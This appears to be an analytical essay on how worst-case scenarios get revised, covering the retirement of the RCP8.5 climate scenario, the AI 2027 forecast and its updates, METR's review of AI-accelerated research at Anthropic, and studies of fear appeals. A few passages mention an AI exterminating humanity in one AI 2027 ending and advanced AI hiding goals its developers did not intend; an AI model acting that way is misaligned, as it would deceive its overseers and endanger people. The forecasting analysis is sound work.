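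In *BAU wow wow* (2020), the NASA climate modeller Gavin Schmidt wrote that he would happily stop saying "business as usual", but that this was not a very substantive change. That is fair for a modeller, since a scenario's name doesn't affect the physics in a model, but the label presented a worst case to city planners and newspaper readers as a forecast.

### The 2026 scenarios

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the scenarios that modelling centres will run for the next IPCC report. The previous report had replaced RCP8.5 with SSP5-8.5, whose emissions they call implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower than the scenario assumed.

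They define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, call plausibility "a subjective judgment", and give no probabilities. When judging the scenarios, they also assume that climate change does not damage the economy, so that researchers who add the damage later don't count it twice. This assumption matters most for the highest scenario, because a world that warmed that much might be too badly harmed to keep burning as much fuel.

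There are seven new scenarios, with plainer names. The project released the final emissions data on September 1, 2026, and Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, put them through a simple climate model to estimate the warming:

| Scenario | Emissions | Warming by 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments abandon climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
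| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts that probably keep warming below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | A later start, then large-scale removal of greenhouse gases | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
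| Very Low | As close to the 1.5°C target as is still plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The figure for the High scenario is slightly lower than the designers' first estimate. In April they expected a range that ended at almost 3.5°C, and Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives about 3.5°C, with more than 4°C still possible. The final emissions data don't seem to explain the change, since Hausfather and colleagues had already calculated about 3.3°C in May from the preliminary version. More likely, the two groups set up the simple climate model differently. Full climate models, whose first results should arrive later in 2026, may give different figures again.

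The drop from earlier worst cases is much larger. In the same simple model, the highest scenarios of the previous three generations all reach between 4.6 and 4.9°C. From 2024 to 2100, the High scenario adds about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air, half as much as SSP5-8.5. Total warming falls by less than half because both totals include the roughly 1.4°C that has already happened. Warming under High continues after 2100 and by about 2150 reaches the level that SSP5-8.5 reaches in 2100.

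Measured emissions also ruled out the most hopeful scenarios. The lowest of the previous set, SSP1-1.9, had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, but actual emissions kept rising. Its replacement allows nearly three times as much carbon dioxide after 2024, and warming peaks at around 1.8°C before falling. Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, presented the loss of the lowest scenario as the drawback to the good news about the highest. Dropping the lowest scenario was much less disputed than dropping the highest, although the designers relied on the same kind of evidence for both.

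### Whether progress or a bad assumption explains the change

Chris Smith, one of the scenarios' designers, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has criticised the scenario for years, thinks this credits climate policy with averting something that was never going to happen. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he compares this reasoning to that of a father who projects his teenage son's growth spurt forward, expects him to be nine feet tall at 28, and credits a balanced diet when the boy stops at six foot two.

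The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on both the old pathways and the new ones, also says that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome. And Hausfather and colleagues don't claim that progress accounts for the whole difference between RCP8.5 and the path the world is on. They compare three levels of warming by 2100:

1. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C.
2. The average baseline scenario leads to about 3.5°C.
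3. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C.

The first gap, of about 1°C, is the difference between a worst case and a typical case, so only the second, of about 0.7°C, is progress. By this estimate, policy and technology account for roughly 40 percent of the apparent improvement. Burgess holds a similar view, that the scenario was always implausible and that technology, and to some extent policy, made it even less plausible.

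What they still disagree about is whether the world could have followed something like RCP8.5 if technology and policy had developed differently.

### What the emissions and coal data show

Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. They then grew much more slowly, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5. Liebreich estimates that coal use grew by less than 10 percent from 2015 to 2025. Coal use would have had to grow by about 26 percent in those ten years to be on a steady path to growing sevenfold by 2100.

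These figures show that the scenario stopped matching reality, but both explanations predict that. Choosing between them depends on what researchers could have known in 2011 and whether coal's growth slowed because of government action.

Pielke's best-known evidence is that RCP8.5 needed about five times the world's proven coal reserves. This is less decisive than it sounds, because reserves include only known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, and the total amount underground is much larger. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that even their new High scenario burns far more fossil fuel than the known reserves, though less than the estimated total. Pielke thinks this repeats RCP8.5's mistake. Burning that much coal is physically possible, but only if people mine ever poorer deposits for decades and find nothing cheaper.

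The evidence on solar power is stronger, because it was available when the scenario was written. The cost of solar panels had been falling for decades, and all four pathways assumed that it would fall more slowly. Continuing the trend in a 2011 forecast would have made a coal-dominated century look much less likely. But as Hausfather and colleagues point out, governments had helped to create the trend. American public research developed solar panels in the 1970s, Germany and Japan subsidised them in the 1990s and 2000s, and China later invested heavily in making them. A forecast that prices would keep falling at the same rate therefore had to assume that government support would continue.

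Coal's share of the world's energy began to fall in about 2013, which counts against giving the 2015 Paris climate agreement much of the credit. Earlier policies could still have contributed. Liebreich himself dates the end of China's coal boom to a government target, set in 2006, to use 20 percent less energy per unit of economic output. If he is right, that policy made RCP8.5 out of date before it appeared. But his date looks too early, because global emissions kept pace with the scenario for several more years.

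On balance, the critics are right about the full path to 2100. Hausfather and colleagues nearly concede this, writing that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, though a doubling was possible. But the critics have not shown that policy made little difference. The estimate of 0.7°C could be too high if, as Pielke argues, the other baselines relied on the same unrealistic return to coal. It could also be too low, because modellers produced many of those baselines after clean energy had started to get cheaper. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that projects warming under existing policies, lowered its figure from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

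### Trump's post and the National Climate Assessment

Conservatives in the United States attacked RCP8.5 for years before its retirement. Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump term that the Heritage Foundation published in 2023, proposed that the Environmental Protection Agency stop using it. In May 2025 an executive order cited the scenario as an example of misleading science and correctly noted that scientists had warned against calling it likely.

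Trump went further in a post on his Truth Social network, writing that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues date the post to late on May 16, 2026, and Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* to May 17. The IPCC had made no such admission, since it neither designs the scenarios nor decides when to retire them. RCP8.5 was also never a forecast, and even if it had been, it would not have expired, because it runs to 2100. But scientists and journalists had called it business as usual for a decade, so many readers could reasonably have believed it was a forecast.

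Several conservative outlets repeated the claim about the IPCC. The New York Post and The Australian both wrote that scientists had acted "quietly", although the designers had worked on the new scenarios since 2023 and had twice opened drafts to public review. Other newspapers treated the change as a sign of progress, or stressed that the range had narrowed at both ends.

On August 25 the US Global Change Research Program proposed to amend the fifth National Climate Assessment, a report on climate change in the United States that Congress requires. The Biden administration published it in 2023. Matthew Wielicki, who heads the programme, gave the public 15 days to comment on the proposal. Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment* reports that he has called climate change an "imaginary problem".

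Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila say in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that the amendment adds caveats calling the worst-case projections implausible. Frazin (2026) also describes a reframing in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*. Opponents, however, often describe the amendment as removing the scenario from the report. The Climate Working Group's draft plan, *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, had proposed replacing the whole report.

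The instructions to federal agencies matter more than the caveats. Agencies are rightly told not to treat the scenario as expected, likely or business as usual. But they are also told not to treat it as "policy-relevant", which doesn't follow from its being unlikely. Policy can reasonably account for unlikely outcomes, just as engineers design dams for floods that will probably never come.

The climate scientist Robert Kopp accepts the first point but still wants the administration to withdraw the amendment. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), he argues that scientists should deal with the new scenarios in the next assessment, under its normal peer review rules. But the administration has already dismissed the more than 400 experts who were starting to prepare that assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants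 to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026).

A supporter of the amendment told The Daily Wire (*White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares for Real World Policy*) that the high scenarios began as stress tests and became the futures officials based policy on. He said that many chapters of the 2023 report still relied on them. In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2026) checked every mention and found the two scenarios in 98 passages. None of these called them business as usual; 84 described them as very high, six as high and eight as neither.

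Dessler's count answers the charge that the report mislabelled the scenario, but not the complaint about reliance, because a chapter can label a scenario correctly and still take most of its striking numbers from that scenario. To test for reliance, someone would have to count how many of the report's main findings change when a lower scenario replaces the high one.

### Slower emissions and a sensitive climate

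Dessler's main argument for keeping a worst case is that warming depends on more than how much people emit. It also depends on how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, since warmer soils and oceans may absorb less of it. Climate sensitivity, meaning how much the planet warms for a given increase in greenhouse gases, matters too, and lower emissions forecasts don't reduce it.

He ran a simple climate model with 841 combinations of settings, all consistent with the warming observed so far. He used the emissions from SSP2-4.5, a middling scenario close to the world's current path. In 0.5 percent of the runs, warming by 2100 exceeded the middle result for SSP5-8.5, which he puts at around 4°C. The old worst-case temperature is therefore still possible, although the emissions modellers used to produce it are not plausible.

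But 0.5 percent of 841 is about four runs, so the exact figure depends on a few extreme settings. In Hausfather's results for the new scenarios, the chance of reaching 4°C under Medium is about 3 percent by 2100 and about 25 percent by 2150. Under High, it is about 60 percent by 2150. Those risks are worth planning for when building a sea wall or a nuclear plant that has to last a century.

This argument supports studying a world that is 4°C warmer more strongly than it supports using RCP8.5 to do so. If a sensitive climate caused the warming, the air would contain less carbon dioxide than in RCP8.5, and the oceans would acidify less. Dessler answers that researchers could study sensitive climates under moderate emissions, but few have done so, while there is a large literature on RCP8.5. Schmidt (RealClimate, 2026) gives the example of ice sheet modelers, who ran only the highest and lowest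 pathways to bracket the possibilities. If planners had to discard every result based on RCP8.5, they would lose most of what they know about how ice sheets might respond to extreme warming.

Burgess warns against using this argument to suggest that retiring the scenario changes nothing. Warming of more than 4°C by 2100 was the expected result under SSP5-8.5 but is now unlikely under current policies, so planners should give it much less weight.

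### Whether the episode damaged trust

Liebreich argues that climate scientists did political harm by relying on the scenario, because it gave opponents of climate action "an enormous and easy attack surface", as he had warned them it would. He offers no survey evidence that anyone lost trust in scientists as a result.

Opponents used the scenario, but most of them didn't need it to make their case. Trump was calling global warming a hoax years before he mentioned RCP8.5. Without it, he would probably have found another example, though perhaps not one where the scientists' own words supported part of what he said.

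The retirement could still have affected people who were undecided. If political leaders' signals matter as much as Brulle and colleagues found, a president's post might lower concern among his supporters whatever scientists had done. To measure the effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same people, before and after May 2026, how much they trusted climate scientists. Even those answers would not show whether people were reacting to the scientists' decision or to Trump's account of it, because many Americans probably first heard of the scenario from him.

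## Revising scenarios that cannot be checked against events

Nobody can track the risk of nuclear war or of losing control over AI as researchers track emissions, so a scenario about either can seem safe from revision until the catastrophe happens. The argument goes as follows:

1. Only observations can justify revising a scenario.
2. Nobody can observe an event that has not occurred.
3. So the scenario stands as written.

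### Whether revision has to wait for an event

People also revise scenarios because they find mistakes in their own reasoning. In July 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks) from 2031 to 2033, the year by which he then thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), published by AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, attributes the change partly to corrections to the group's forecasting model.

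People can check many of the assumptions in a scenario even if the event it describes has never happened. A scenario of accidental nuclear war, for example, might assume that both sides keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. If they stopped doing so, the scenario would need revising.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI that could transform the economy would become affordable. She had to assume how much companies would spend, how cheap computing would get and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed, and these assumptions could be checked before such AI existed. A retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found her close on spending and prices but far off on algorithms, which had improved by 200 percent a year rather than the 30 percent she had assumed. Over five years, 30 percent a year compounds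 to about a fourfold gain, and 200 percent to about a 240-fold gain.

The argument is right about some assumptions. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that nobody can check the claim that an AI is "aligned", meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, until something goes seriously wrong. In many scenarios, only the early steps are easy to observe. Suppose a scenario has three steps, each with a 50 percent chance if the one before it happens, so the whole scenario has a 12.5 percent chance. If the first step doesn't happen, the scenario can no longer happen as written. If it does, the chance rises only to 25 percent, because the other two steps are as uncertain as before.

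If there were no evidence at all about a scenario, people should keep whatever confidence they had in it at the start, which may have been very little. Saying that the scenario "stands" would wrongly suggest that it had passed a test.

A forecast can need revising before its date passes if the expected early signs don't appear. A stress test needs revising when the system it tests changes. In the 2000s, American regulators regularly stress-tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the country's mortgage lending. The regulators didn't update the test's statistical model as mortgages became much riskier, and both companies were still passing in 2008, months before the government had to take them over.

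### Indicators and grades

The most direct way to check a scenario early is to name in advance an indicator and the value that would change the author's mind. Anthropic did something like this in its safety policy for the point at which AI greatly speeds up its own development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's two conditions. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

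In August 2026 Anthropic said its models had not reached that point, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* It then let METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examine the claim inside the company for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found test scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company said only that it "may imminently" do so.

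Even an indicator with a number in it left room for dispute, because test scores can show that progress has doubled but not why, and the second condition is about the cause. Outsiders also can't check METR's answer, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that this evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

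Grading a prediction works only if the prediction was clear. One prediction gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* could easily mark it false. It rated Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make this hard to judge. A prediction may also lack a clear probability. Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* could not determine from the company's statements how likely it thought this was.

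### Reviews and expert surveys

Periodic review suits scenarios that have no probability to grade. The European think tank CFG began its AI scenarios with 25 factors that might shape the technology, revised the scenarios as events made them outdated, and stated a cut-off date of April 2025 for new developments. Stating a cut-off date takes little effort and lets readers see how old the assumptions are. However, periodic review is slow. RCP8.5 and its successor remained in use for six years after the 2020 critique in *Nature*.

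Researchers can also ask experts the same questions every year or two. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. But when AI Impacts asked in 2023 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Since an occupation is presumably made up of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many of the experts had no settled view. Repeated surveys are a better guide to the direction of expert opinion than to the date itself.

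### What a forecasting tournament can test

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to check judgment about catastrophes. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events. They forecast risks up to 2100 and spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, a gap that their discussions hardly narrowed.

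Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also included questions that would resolve within a few years. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI on several other tests, the superforecasters by more.

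The Olympiad question alone favours the experts by nearly four to one, but this does not establish that they are also right about extinction. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI questions were closely related, so one mistaken view about the speed of progress could have caused errors on all of them. People's accuracy on the short-term questions also had no clear relation to how much existential risk they expected.

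Forecasters can agree about how AI will score on the next test but disagree about what the score means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later. But it also notes that someone might expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think test scores are a poor guide to it. A run of high scores would barely change that person's view.

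The tournament is therefore good evidence that superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, though it bears only weakly on whether that progress will kill anyone. It should lower people's confidence in any argument that AI is safe because it will improve slowly.

### What *AI 2027* claimed

*AI 2027* is an unusually good example for testing these methods, because its authors filled it with dates and numbers and then graded themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. The story, which they published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain:

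1. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and companies start using them to write code.
2. By the end of 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast.
3. In early 2027, AI takes over coding completely, and by the end of the year it has improved itself into superintelligence.
4. In one of two endings, AI exterminates humanity by about 2030.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a specific one gives people definite hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. Kokotajlo had tried the specific approach before, in a 2021 story about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that story almost entirely right, though the story expected American limits on chip exports to China about two years too late. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also helped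 write *AI 2027*, so the praise is not independent.

### How its authors graded 2025

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first year of the story with what had happened. Progress on the numerical measures was at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Some of the measures were:

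| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When the leading company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The project then estimated new dates from the overall pace. The takeover of coding was due about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, and happen in late 2027. Superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. Growth in computing power and staff will probably slow, and adjusting for this moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

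This is a sensible way to revise a scenario, but the 65 percent figure depends heavily on how the results are combined. The project averaged them by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. The choice is reasonable, but the project made it after seeing the results.

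One of the grades depended on which version of the prediction was used. METR estimates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Progress on this measure was 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the project's original model, but 66 percent of the pace in the project's published graph, which contained an error.

The grade for research speed-up was only 17 percent. Replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, the project said this was mostly because it had revised its estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. Part of the shortfall therefore came from a mistaken starting point rather than slow progress. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent.

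### How the dates moved

The authors have also kept a record of their median dates for AGI:

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

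In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo postponed his date by about two and a half years and Lifland postponed his by about three and a half. Both changes were small compared with Lifland's revisions between 2021 and 2025, which had brought his date 29 years closer, but the postponements were the changes that made the news.

On April 2, 2026, the authors moved their dates earlier again, in a post that AI Futures Project subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They moved the dates slightly earlier once more in August.

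The largest change came on November 10, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

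They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That put events five months ahead of their scenario, though in February they had judged events to be running behind it. Less than three months before the new calculation, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

How much people should change their minds after such a surprise depends on how much they trust the measurement and how much they trusted the model. Suppose METR would report a speed-up like this 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Someone who fully accepted the model's 4 percent should then be 25 percent sure that the speed-up is real, while someone who started at 20 percent because they suspected the model's estimate was too low should be 67 percent sure. Lifland and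 colleagues also had other evidence, including Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI was doing, but they call METR's report the biggest single influence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are updating too quickly. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but now thinks that more computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. He also points out that the report is about automating AI research, while many sceptics doubt a later step, from AI that excels at research to AI that excels at everything. The evidence doesn't bear on that step, so those sceptics have little reason to change their minds.

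By contrast, the blogger Zvi thinks, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that forecasters should have made much of this change months earlier, when the companies were already describing how fast they were moving. But he worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

Tadepalli's point about the later step seems right, and it applies to the part of the forecast with the widest range. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The case for an earlier superhuman researcher is stronger, though outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much".

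### Whether *AI 2027* was a forecast

When the authors moved their dates later in the winter of 2025–26, news outlets reported that they had backed away from a prediction of doomsday. Inc.'s headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The Croatian site tportal asked whether the AI apocalypse was being postponed (*AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*). In Romania, HotNews.ro reported that the expert had changed his mind (*Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026).

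The authors replied that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. They also complained that reporters had compared two kinds of estimate. For most of the authors, 2027 or 2028 had been the mode, the single most likely year, while the new dates came from a model with its settings at their median values. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the mode comes well before the median. Someone can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030.

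The mix-up made the change look larger than it was. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reported that the date for AI taking over coding had slipped about four years, from 2027 to 2031. But Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was already 2030 when the scenario appeared, and by February 2026 his median for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s.

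The record supports the authors' account of what they believed. But the scenario had a year in its title and a month for each development, and readers took it as a forecast from the start. In 2025 the technology site DIGIT reported that the scenario "predicts" AI capable of automating AI research within two years. The Japanese writer thought it was useful as a thought experiment but close to fortune-telling because it named a specific year. The Romanian and Croatian articles both mentioned that 2027 was only one possibility, but anyone who read only the headlines would have missed this.

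Both sides have a point, but printing the medians as prominently as the scenario's title would have prevented much of the confusion. Its authors acknowledge they hadn't reported the old medians very prominently, and have since added a paragraph on their uncertainty to the foreword.

They also cannot give the same reply about the new forecast. In November they wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, so this time they did predict the year, and it could pass without such a researcher arriving.

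### What would force a revision

The table lists five assumptions from *AI 2027*. The middle column gives the scenario's own figures, as the project restated them in February 2026. The right column gives illustrative thresholds at which the scenario should be rewritten.

| Assumption | Indicator | Result that would force a revision |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research on better AI | Speed-up in algorithm research, 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | An independent estimate below 1.3 |
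| AI can work alone for longer | Coding tasks completed 80% of the time, about three working weeks long by the end of 2026 | Tasks shorter than one week |
| AI is worth a great deal to customers | Leading company's annualised revenue, $55 billion in 2026 | A year without growth |
| AI that excels at research soon excels at everything | Performance in other fields after AI has taken over research | Little improvement within a year |
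| Advanced AI may hide goals its developers did not intend | No agreed measure | Unknown |

Results well above the predicted values should also lead to a revision, towards earlier dates. The first three rows can be checked now or soon, though the project expects the length of coding tasks to become harder to measure as AI improves. The fourth can't be checked until the third stage of the story has begun, which may be too late to be useful. Nobody knows how to fill in the last row, which covers the step from powerful technology to extinction.

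### The costs of revising

Revising a scenario in public lets opponents say that it was wrong all along, as Trump did when climate scientists retired RCP8.5. Leaving it alone is usually more comfortable for the author, but planners and journalists then keep using a claim the author no longer believes. Outdated scenarios may last so long because revising them embarrasses their authors, while the bad decisions they lead to harm other people.

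Revising too often is a mistake as well. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that there is a limit to how much a rational person's forecast should move. If someone starts by giving an event a probability p, and they square each later change and add up the squares until the outcome is known, the total should on average be

p × (1 − p)

For a forecast that starts at 30 percent, the squared changes should add up to no more than 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) on average. Someone who moves up or down by ten percentage points with each week's headlines adds 0.01 every time and reaches that limit in 21 weeks. A forecaster can exceed the limit on one question through bad luck, but one who exceeds it on many questions is reacting to noise.

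This test needs a series of probabilities for the same event by the same date. It can't be applied to a series of median dates, so it can't show whether Kokotajlo was tracking the evidence carefully or overreacting when he moved his median from 2027 to the end of 2030 and back. The AI Futures Project would make the question answerable if each update gave the probability of AGI by the same few years.

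Revising on a regular schedule, with exceptions only for results that the author named in advance, avoids most of the noise and makes each revision look less like an admission of error. The project has tried to publish quarterly, though its second-quarter update came out in August. It rushed out the November update because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. An unexpected doubling in the pace of research is a good reason to break a schedule, but a hurried revision is more likely to need correction.

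The November forecast applies only if companies and governments do not substantially slow AI development on purpose. If they do slow it and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the authors can fairly say the condition failed, but critics will say another predicted date has passed. The authors could avoid much of that dispute by stating now how large a slowdown would count as substantial.

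## How to communicate long-horizon risks

Audiences remember only part of a warning. Many readers of *AI 2027*, for example, remembered the year in its title but forgot its authors' uncertainty about the date. Anyone who warns of a distant catastrophe has to decide how frightening to be, how near to make the danger seem, what to call it and which numbers to give. Researchers have tested most of these choices on the public, usually in short online experiments about health or climate change. They know much less about officials, who must decide what to do about a warning as well as whether to believe it.

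### Whether to frighten people

A "fear appeal" is a message that describes the harm people will suffer unless they follow its advice. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work. Opponents argue that frightened people become defensive and stop listening.

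The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), found that fear usually makes a message slightly more persuasive. It combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants, most of them in studies of health messages. On average, the more frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put about 61 percent of the frightened group above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 percent if fear made no difference.

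Warnings had about twice the effect (0.43 against 0.21) when they also included an assurance that people could follow the advice or that following it would work. The effect was also twice as large for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising. Someone warning about nuclear war can ask people for a single action, such as signing a petition, but can't honestly promise that signing it will remove the danger.

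Making a frightening message more frightening had no detectable benefit. In the 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear, the average difference was -0.05 (95 percent confidence interval -0.34 to 0.24). This doesn't rule out a modest effect in either direction, but the result is no reason for writers to make a grave danger sound more gruesome.

For climate change, the effect of fear depends on what the communicator wants people to do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature. Everyone then answered questions about their climate beliefs and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about the climate on social media. They could then do up to eight pages of a dull number-checking task, and the researchers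 paid to plant a tree for each page.

A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, the largest effect of any intervention on any outcome. But it reduced the number of trees people earned. It also reduced support for climate policy among people with low or moderate belief in climate change.

The gloomy message may have reduced tree planting partly because it was long and participants ran out of patience. The interventions that reduced planting were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other interventions appeared to increase planting, but some of the negative effects remained. Participants may also have felt that planting a few trees was pointless after reading about a planetary disaster. If so, the result fits the health research, because the message frightened people without offering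 them an action that matched the danger.

### Whether to make the danger feel near

Psychologists often say that people neglect climate change because it is "psychologically distant", meaning that it seems to affect the far future, other places or other people. The usual advice is to talk about local floods and heatwaves. In the 63-country experiment, reducing this distance raised belief in climate change more than any other intervention did, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and it also reduced tree planting.

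*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews opinion polls and finds that in many countries most people already think climate change is happening now or will happen soon, and that it will affect their own area. Experiments that made climate change feel closer did not consistently lead to more action. Some of the reviewed studies even found that people who thought others would suffer most were more willing to act.

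The small gain in the global experiment supports their view. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left few people to persuade. The gain was largest among people who were unsure, and people who started below 35 also gained.

Extinction probably seems more distant to people than climate change does. In YouGov's 2023 poll, only 18 percent of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. A message that made extinction seem nearer could therefore change beliefs more, but it would need evidence that the danger is near. Climate communicators can cite measured warming and local weather records, but people warning about nuclear war between great powers have no local example to cite.

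Another intervention avoided that difficulty by making the future victims, rather than the danger, feel closer. Participants wrote a letter, for a child close to them to read in the future, about what they were doing to limit climate change. This increased support for climate policy by 2.6 points, more than any other intervention, and worked at nearly every level of initial belief in climate change, but it too failed to make people plant more trees. The letter should also suit other distant risks because it makes no claim about when the catastrophe will come, though nobody seems to have tested this.

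### "Crisis" and "emergency"

In 2019 The Guardian told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change". Later experiments suggest that such changes in wording make little difference to readers. Feldman and Hart (2021) showed Americans climate news that used different terms and found almost no effect on how readers felt or what they were willing to do, though "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible.

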